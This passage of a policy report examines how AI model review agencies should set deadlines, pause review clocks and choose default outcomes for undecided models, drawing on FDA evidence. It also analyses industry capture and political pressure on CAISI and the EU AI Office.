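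The study then followed 337 drugs that companies had submitted since 1993. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 5% of other drugs received a warning, about 15% of the drugs approved just before a deadline would.

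Difficult drugs may take longer to review, so that more of them reach the final weeks. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. They also compared drugs approved in those weeks with ones approved at the same stage of review before 1992, when there was no deadline, and the result held. That makes rushing a more likely cause, though statistical controls can't fully measure how hard an application was to judge. The study's evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggests that rushing may have shortened late discussions about labels and warnings.

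Later studies reached different conclusions. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), Schick, Miller and other FDA researchers, including one who had written the agency's 2008 reply, examined drugs from an internal database. They concluded that easily quantified information from the review generally didn't predict later safety problems, apart from an initial boxed warning or priority status. They thought reviewers might not have been able to avoid the problems, given the data available during the review. But a hurried discussion of a label is hard to quantify, so this finding doesn't rule out rushing as a cause.

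Nicholas Downing and colleagues found support for the original result in the same year. They followed 222 new treatments for a median of 11.7 years. PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* reports that safety events were 1.9 times as frequent among treatments approved near a deadline. The events included milder safety notices as well as boxed warnings and withdrawals. Treatments with the shortest reviews had fewer events, so a quick review isn't necessarily careless. The FDA may have finished early because the evidence was clear.

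Removing formal deadlines wouldn't end the rush either. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that December accounted for 15% of drug approvals in the United States and 21% in a group of other countries and the EU. An even spread would give 8%. No agency had a formal quota for December, and the paper attributes the pattern to officials finishing outstanding work before the year ends. Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported adverse effects, though the public may still have gained overall if regulators were otherwise too cautious, the paper adds.

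The FDA's response to that study offers one argument for formal deadlines. An FDA spokesperson said that before the 1992 law almost 40% of approvals came in December, and that approvals had since become more spread out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*. Separate deadlines for each drug seem to have replaced one large annual rush with many small ones. An AI agency should likewise time each review from the day a complete file arrives, rather than set a shared deadline such as the end of the budget year.

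The agency could also adapt a proposal from Cohen and colleagues, who suggest that some drugs approved in busy periods should go into a "holding tank" for a second look before final approval. If 6 of an agency's 20 full reviews finished in the last two weeks before their deadlines, a second team could spend a week rechecking each of those 6. That would take 6 of the 384 team-weeks in the earlier example. The second look would give the agency some evidence of whether it had rushed, long before it could learn this from problems after release. For the drugs that Downing and colleagues followed, the median time to a first safety event was 4.2 years.

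### Stopping the clock

Reviewers can't test a model they haven't received, so most systems let an agency pause the deadline while it waits for the company. In EU merger cases, for example, the Commission can pause its deadline if a company fails to supply information the Commission has formally demanded. The FDA can end a round of review with a letter listing an application's shortcomings, and a new review period starts when the company resubmits.

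Both sides can abuse these rules. Suppose an agency has 20 weeks and sends three requests for information, each of which takes the developer three weeks to answer. If the clock stops while the developer answers, the review takes 29 weeks, but the agency can report that it met its 20-week target. It could also send a needless request to gain time. Companies often agree to such pauses because they fear a hasty refusal. The EPA, for example, can pause its review of a new chemical if the company consents, and few companies want to say no to the officials who will decide their case.

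If the review clock keeps running while the regulator waits for information, a developer can use up the time. It might send 40,000 pages of unsorted records, or provide access so slow that 10,000 hours of testing take six weeks instead of four days. This tactic works best when the model can be released by default once the deadline passes. In merger law, after an agency makes a "second request" for information, the final waiting period begins only when the companies have substantially complied, so they gain nothing by stalling. Each agency can make only one such request per deal, which gives its lawyers a reason to ask for everything at once.

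An AI statute could combine these rules. The clock would start when the reviewers confirm that their access works at the agreed speed. The agency would have one week to say that a file is incomplete and could stop the clock once, for a specific request. It would then publish the time on the clock and the total time since notification. A long gap between the two would mean that either the developer was uncooperative or the agency was hiding its delays.

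### Choosing the default

The best default for an undecided model depends on the chance p that it is dangerous, the harm H it would do if it is, and the loss C from delaying it if it is safe.

If the law allows release, the expected cost is p × H. If it bars release, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Barring release is therefore better when

H ÷ C > (1 − p) ÷ p.

If a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, the right-hand side is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. If delaying a safe model would cost €20 million, the law should bar release when a dangerous one would do more than 19 × €20 million = €380 million of harm.

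| Chance that the undecided model is dangerous | How many times C the harm must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 2.4% (a model that passed the good test described earlier) | About 40 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% (all flagged models in the earlier example) | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |

This calculation assumes that delaying a dangerous model causes no loss. If the delay also causes a loss of C, because most of the model's uses are harmless, the harm needed to justify barring release at a 5% chance of danger rises from 19 to 20 times C. The weight given to irreversible harm has a larger effect. An official who gives it triple weight, like the one in the pathogen case, would bar release once the harm exceeded about 6.3 times C, instead of 19.

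The table also shows why the same default doesn't suit every late case. A model that has passed its main tests and is waiting only for paperwork is much less worrying than one that reviewers haven't started on. Models still under review at a deadline are also unlikely to be typical, since the easy cases tend to finish first. A legislature that bases the default on the average flagged model may therefore underestimate the danger of the late ones. It could instead base the default on the tests completed by the deadline, so that a model that had failed one would have to wait.

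### When nobody can recall the model

The calculation so far treats H as fixed, but H depends on how the model is released. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers and the agency finishes its review a little late, the developer can still avoid much of the harm by withdrawing the model. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy, so a later decision can't undo the release.

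Suppose a dangerous model would cause €1 billion of harm, spread evenly over 50 weeks, and that delaying a safe model costs €2 million a week. The agency misses its deadline by five weeks, and the chance that the model is dangerous is again 5%.

| What happens during the five weeks | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The developer offers the model on its own servers | 5% × €100 million | €5 million |
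| The developer publishes the weights | 5% × €1 billion | €50 million |
| The developer has to wait | 95% × €10 million | €9.5 million |

The default should depend on how the developer releases the model. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the harm at stake in those five weeks is only 10 times the cost of delay, which is below 19, so the law should allow release. If the developer publishes the weights, the harm at stake is 100 times the cost of delay, so the developer should wait.

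The result for the hosted model assumes that harm builds up gradually and that the agency can get the model withdrawn. If the danger is a single catastrophe that could happen in the first week, a recall may come too late. Theft of the weights would also make the release irreversible, which is another reason to check the developer's security before relying on a recall.

Each extra week of waiting costs an expected €1.9 million, so after about 26 weeks the cost of delay exceeds the €50 million expected cost of publishing the weights at once. A default that bars release therefore needs its own time limit. The case could go to another body before the 26 weeks ran out, and that body would have to decide using the evidence available. Without a time limit, an understaffed agency could keep a harmless open model off the market for years, and small developers and researchers who depend on free models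 would bear much of the cost.

A developer could also offer the model on its servers during the review and publish the weights afterwards. If that avoided 80% of the cost of delay, the five weeks would cost €5 million in expected harm and €1.9 million in lost benefits. The total of €6.9 million is less than a full ban would cost and far less than publishing immediately would. It is more than the €5 million for a model whose developer never planned to publish the weights, because some users need their own copy.

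The AI Act has no waiting period of this kind. A developer can publish a model's weights the day after notifying the Commission. If an order to withdraw them arrives a week later, the developer can take down the official download page but can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

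## Protecting reviews from industry capture and political pressure

A deadline can make an agency decide on time, but it can't stop officials from favouring a developer they depend on or giving the answer a minister wants. Such bias is hard to prove because the resulting decision may look like an honest mistake.

### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because each company has a lot at stake while each consumer loses only a little. Established companies may therefore welcome strict rules that keep competitors out. In AI, a large developer might support a review so expensive that start-ups couldn't afford it.

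Other definitions are much broader. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as the process through which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". That definition would include a developer pointing out a real mistake in an agency's test.

Daniel Carpenter, who also studied the FDA's deadlines, and the historian David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). To show capture, a critic has to:

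1. explain what the public interest required;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry acted to bring this about and plausibly caused the change.

Suppose that in one year an agency finds serious problems in 2 of 20 models from developers that have hired its former staff, and in 6 of 20 models from other developers. Even if the agency treated all developers alike, chance would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. If the same rates held for four years, chance would be a poor explanation, but the developers that hired former staff might build safer models. To show favoritism, a critic would have to retest the models that passed and then find evidence, such as emails or meeting records, that those developers had obtained lenient treatment.

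The first requirement is also difficult in AI policy, because people disagree about what regulation is for. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts which goals would serve the public and got 14 different answers. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than 7. Reviews of flagged models have a narrower purpose, so it is easier to tell when one has failed. If a model can help someone make a pathogen and the agency reports that it can't, the review has failed under almost any definition of the public interest.

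### Telling capture from politicisation and understaffing

Politicisation occurs when elected officials or their appointees steer technical findings or enforcement for political ends. An agency that publishes no evaluations for six months could be captured, politicised or just understaffed.

| Explanation | What outsiders would expect to find | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Developers that lobby, grant access or hire former officials get easier reviews than others | Legal powers of access; cooling-off periods; separating promotion from supervision |
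| Politicisation | Results change with the government, or depend on which companies it likes | Protection from dismissal; a duty to publish |
| Lack of resources | Reviews are late or shallow for every developer, including those without influence | Money and staff |

A larger budget would help an understaffed agency, but a captured one might spend it on more lenient reviews. The two problems can also overlap, since a government that dislikes supervision may keep an agency small on purpose.

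Pressure can also come from outside the AI industry and make an agency too strict. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the interests of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. These groups might press a central AI regulator to restrict models that compete with them, even if the models are safe.

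### How developers can gain influence over reviews

Developers can influence reviews most directly by controlling access to their models. CAISI and AISI need developers' consent to test a model, so staff who write a harsh report risk losing access to the next one. That risk can affect the report's wording even if the developer never makes a threat.

Agencies also depend on developers' expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. Companies can promote their internal practices as "best practices", which competitors with different designs may struggle to follow. An agency that borrows a developer's tests and danger levels may also adopt the developer's judgement, even if nobody lobbied for it.

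Staff who move between agencies and companies may bring useful knowledge or divided loyalties. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. AISI and the AI Office have also hired from developers. Without such recruits, the agencies would know far less about how to test a model.

Evidence from other fields suggests that the hope of a future job can make officials lenient, but doesn't always do so. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them, and that these patents were of lower quality. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those who later joined law firms that defend clients against the agency had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show their skill. The study did find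 some sign of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. The hope of a job with a developer could make AI evaluators tougher or more lenient, depending on whether they think it prefers to hire people who find serious flaws in its models or people who don't cause trouble.

An agency's mandate can create a conflict of interest even if every official is honest. Until 2010, the US Minerals Management Service both collected revenue from offshore oil and regulated drilling safety. A 2008 investigation found that staff in its Denver-area office had accepted gifts from oil companies. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the government split the agency's work among three new bodies.

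Removing a regulator's conflict of interest may not be enough to prevent industry capture, however. Congress ended the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote air travel in 1996, but the agency still relied too heavily on Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX.

### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on AI. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024, mostly with experts in the United States. The sample included researchers, think-tank staff and two people who had worked as congressional staffers, but nobody then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed participants a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most. The table gives the most common answers.

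| Channel | Interviews that identified it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' regard for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees didn't think the industry had already captured American AI policy, but many worried about the industry's influence. They mostly feared weak rules or none at all, rather than the strict rules that keep out competitors in Stigler's account. One described industry attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act, which would have meant the Act covered fewer models.

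The study records what experts believed and does not measure influence. Its sample of 17 was small, and showing interviewees a list of channels may have prompted some of their answers. The study is also less useful for understanding reviews of individual models, because the interviewees said much less about enforcement than about the content of policy.

Public consultations seem to be a less important channel for industry capture than critics feared. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI, looking for signs that companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the rest, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. But the study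 covers only public comments, and a developer can save its best material for a private briefing or for the test results it gives an agency.

News reports are better at showing what companies attempt than what they achieve. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, used news articles from around major AI events to map how companies influence policy. It identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. These patterns could help establish that the industry acted, which is part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. To meet the rest, a researcher would have to show that a particular action made a particular policy worse.

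### What happened to CAISI

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, in November 2023. The institute's weak position became clear in January 2025, on the first day of President Trump's second term, when the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing staff who were still on probation. Virtually everyone at the institute was on probation, according to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. The institute kept its staff, but its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, as reported in CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*.

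On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI, removing "safety" from its title. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes him saying "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The centre continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, points to two new roles that favour the industry. CAISI became the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and Lutnick told it to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

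In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason.

The 2 June executive order that called for the voluntary 30-day framework also gave security officials a larger role. It directed the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

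A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while they carried out the order. The report, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. These people also said that some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. A White House spokeswoman responded that the whole administration was working closely together.

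Republican senator Ted Budd objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's reports helped American researchers and made businesses aware of security flaws in Chinese models.

CAISI kept testing, but its findings seem to have had little effect on major decisions that summer. According to Transformer, CAISI apparently tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, had formal authority over the decision, but Transformer describes it as the result of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

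On 29 September Trump and leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, commission outside assessments and create independent board committees to act on the results, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The accord is voluntary, though "morally binding" according to its text. ABC News reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies. The companies could therefore choose their own assessors with no public agency checking the work.

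On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the force has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to AI's risks and opportunities. If that period began with the announcement, it ends around the start of February 2027. CAISI also became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

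The centre showed no immediate sign of greater independence after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report, based on two unnamed former officials, that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. The plan to move three senior staff was already public in October, so the elections probably didn't cause the change.

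The administration also withheld key documents about its voluntary testing framework that month. In September, it had agreed to a deal with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for the records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The security case for secrecy

The administration has a reasonable argument for giving security agencies a larger role. Attackers could use a detailed report on a model's hacking ability to choose a model and get the most from it. The NSA also has classified knowledge of real attacks that a civilian laboratory lacks. Budd himself praised the NSA's expertise and accepted the need to protect critical infrastructure.

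Working closely with political leaders can also make an evaluator more influential. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former official of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director. By Transformer's assessment, AISI has more influence across government than CAISI does. Some people told the Associated Press that moving CAISI's officials closer to Trump could bring CAISI more attention and money.

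But these arguments don't justify complete silence. CAISI could publish which model it tested, when, and its overall conclusion, while keeping the methods secret. AISI continued to publish results about models' hacking abilities throughout the summer and autumn of 2026. The reported ban was also supposed to last only while officials implemented the June order, but CAISI still hadn't resumed publication five months later.

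The evidence suggests politicisation and a struggle between officials more than industry capture. The public probably lost useful information, but nobody has shown that AI companies caused the halt. The Journal's sources say OpenAI discussed CAISI's importance with the administration and wanted CAISI to keep its power. OpenAI may still have been acting in its own interest, since it may prefer testers who can't delay a release to security officials who might. The 2025 change of mission suits the industry better, but that doesn't prove that companies brought it about.

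### The AI Office inside the Commission

The EU AI Office has a firmer legal basis than CAISI, but it is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency. EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government, which gives the office some protection from member states. The office has no similar protection from the Commission's own priorities.

One of those priorities is to promote AI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* describes six units. Only two, those for regulation and safety, deal mainly with the AI Act. The others support research, innovation and the use of AI in areas such as health. The same director could have to report both on how many European companies had adopted AI and on whether a popular model should leave the market.

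The Commission also negotiates trade for the whole EU, and the United States has repeatedly linked trade to European digital rules. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations hurt American companies. On a visit to Brussels in November, Lutnick tied lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. He oversaw CAISI, whose mission by then included opposing foreign regulation.

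American companies had asked for this kind of help. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reports that in March 2025 Google urged the government to deter foreign measures that restrict AI development. A group of business organisations made a similar complaint about EU members and other countries. But Trump had already threatened tariffs in February, so these requests can't have prompted his policy, though they may have strengthened it.

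Some evidence suggests that trade pressure can delay enforcement. In September 2025 the European Commission postponed a competition fine against Google, reportedly because its trade commissioner feared the effect on tariff talks with the United States. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. Pressure from Washington didn't stop the decision, but the case shows that trade officials can intervene in a decision about a company's conduct.

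It is harder to tell why the EU changed the AI Act. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and the final version delayed some rules for high-risk AI systems. American pressure may have contributed, but so may a request for a pause from dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral. Some authorities and companies were also not ready for the rules. The delay didn't cover the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which took effect as planned in August 2026.

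An AI Office case against an American developer would be a clearer test. If the Office's engineers recommended a restriction and the Commission rejected it during trade talks, outsiders would need to see both the recommendation and the Commission's reasons for rejecting it.

### Safeguards and what they leave open

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A statutory basis | Abolishing the agency or rewriting its mission by order | Cutting its budget; ignoring its findings |
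| A fixed term for the head | Dismissal for an unwelcome result | Choosing a loyal replacement; leaving the post vacant |
| A duty to publish | Suppressing a finding quietly | Pressure on staff before they write it; excessive secrecy |
| Cooling-off periods | Going easy on a future employer | Sympathy that comes from a shared background |
| Separating promotion from supervision | Sacrificing safety to meet targets for growth | Pressure from lobbyists or ministers |

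FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and provide $20 million a year, although its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave its parent institute and gain new powers, according to Transformer. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

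A statute would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing CAISI or dropping the tasks Congress gave it. But most of the pressure in 2026 took other forms, such as removing a director and stopping publication. A law that only listed CAISI's tasks would not have prevented either action.

A fixed term would help with the first. Burns lost his post after four days, too soon for anyone to have judged his work. If the law had set a five-year term and allowed dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, the White House would have had to give a reason that a court could check. The law should also name a career official to take over if the post falls vacant, since a president could otherwise weaken the agency by appointing nobody.

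Protecting a review agency's director from dismissal may be hard in the United States. In *Seila Law v Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't protect the single head of a powerful regulator from dismissal by the president. A director who only tests models and reports the results has a better case for protection than one who can restrict models, but the question would probably go to court.

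The choice of director matters as well as the length of the term. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), David Lewis compared American federal programmes using performance grades from the Bush administration's budget office. Programmes run by political appointees got lower grades than those run by career civil servants. The career managers had more experience of their own agencies and stayed longer, and both were associated with better grades. The appointees had more education and more varied careers, but neither made a measurable difference to the grades.

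Lewis's result is more convincing because the president's own staff gave the grades and had little reason to mark down his appointees. It still doesn't prove that appointees caused the lower grades, since presidents may send them to programmes that are already in trouble. The grades also measured general management rather than the accuracy of technical findings. The study supports choosing an AI agency head with evaluation experience and keeping that person for several years, rather than excluding everyone from outside government.

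Requiring the agency to publish its evaluations would do the most to prevent what reportedly happened to CAISI in June. A rule could give the agency 30 days after finishing an evaluation to release the model's name and version, the kinds of test and the main result. If officials withheld a report for security reasons, they would have to send the full text to a congressional committee and announce that the report existed, so that outsiders would at least know it was missing.

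The technical staff should also sign the findings before any political appointee sees them. A 2019 dispute over a hurricane forecast shows why. After Trump said that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit Alabama, the local forecasting office told the public that it wouldn't. Its parent agency, which like CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, then criticised the office in an unsigned statement. An independent panel later found that the acting head had broken the agency's scientific integrity policy, so the policy helped to establish what went wrong but hadn't prevented the statement.

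The best cooling-off rule would depend on whether a person is joining the agency from a developer or leaving for one. Someone who joins from a developer could recuse themselves from reviewing that company's models for two years and still review its competitors' models. An agency with eight teams can usually assign another team to the former employer's models. Rules for people who leave are harder to set, because a long unpaid ban on working for developers would discourage people from joining the agency.

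The agency could instead pay departing evaluators to wait before joining companies whose models they had reviewed. If four evaluators a year left for such companies, paying each a full year's salary at IFP's figure of $195,200 would cost about $780,000, roughly 5% of CAISI's 2026 budget including its loan. A six-month wait would cost half as much, and most of what they knew about current models would probably be outdated by the end of it.

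Moving an office is not enough to separate supervision from promotion. One American proposal would take CAISI out of its parent institute but leave it in the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. According to Transformer, some legislators have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. Each has useful expertise, but the War Department also buys advanced models and might not want to delay one it planned to use. An independent agency would avoid both conflicts, though it would have no cabinet member to defend its budget.

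The EU could also create a separate agency, but under Court of Justice case law dating from *Meroni* (1958), EU institutions can't give such bodies broad discretion over policy. A new agency could probably test models and publish the results, while the Commission would still decide whether to restrict a model. In the meantime, the Commission could give its safety and regulation units their own budget and a head with no responsibility for promoting AI.

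None of these measures would give CAISI or AISI the legal power to test closed models, as the Commission has, so their staff would still have a reason to stay on good terms with developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to fund and accredit evaluators, which would make private testers less dependent on the companies that pay them.

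### Independence and democratic control

The main objection to these safeguards is that nobody elected the evaluators. Voters can remove a government that bans a useful model or allows a dangerous one, but not an official with a protected five-year term. If an administration won an election by promising lighter regulation, its supporters could also fairly object if a permanent agency carried on as before.

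The objection applies to decisions about acceptable risk, but much less to factual findings. A new government can decide to tolerate more risk from the model in the earlier pathogen test, but winning an election doesn't entitle it to report the 4 dangerous answers as 1. An agency can therefore have protected powers to test models and publish the results, while ministers or legislators decide how much danger justifies a restriction.

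Existing law offers ways to combine independence with political control. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), a case about data protection authorities, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that independence from government was undemocratic in itself. A parliament could still define an authority's powers, have a say in appointing its leaders and require it to report. Britain allows more direct intervention in monetary policy, where the Treasury can give the Bank of England instructions in extreme economic circumstances, but its order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it.

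An AI law could similarly let a minister overrule an agency's recommendation, provided the minister signs the decision and publishes the reasons alongside the agency's findings. If the minister let a model stay on sale because it benefits hospitals, voters could judge whether that was worth the risk. When officials privately get a finding changed or withheld, voters have less information to hold them to account.

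Independence from politicians can also make capture more likely. An agency that rarely hears from ministers may hear mostly from developers, who supply the models it reviews, know its staff and follow every technical detail. Legislators can balance that influence by questioning the agency's officials in public, if they have some technical staff of their own. They should be able to ask why the agency cleared a model and see the test results, but not to demand a different decision.
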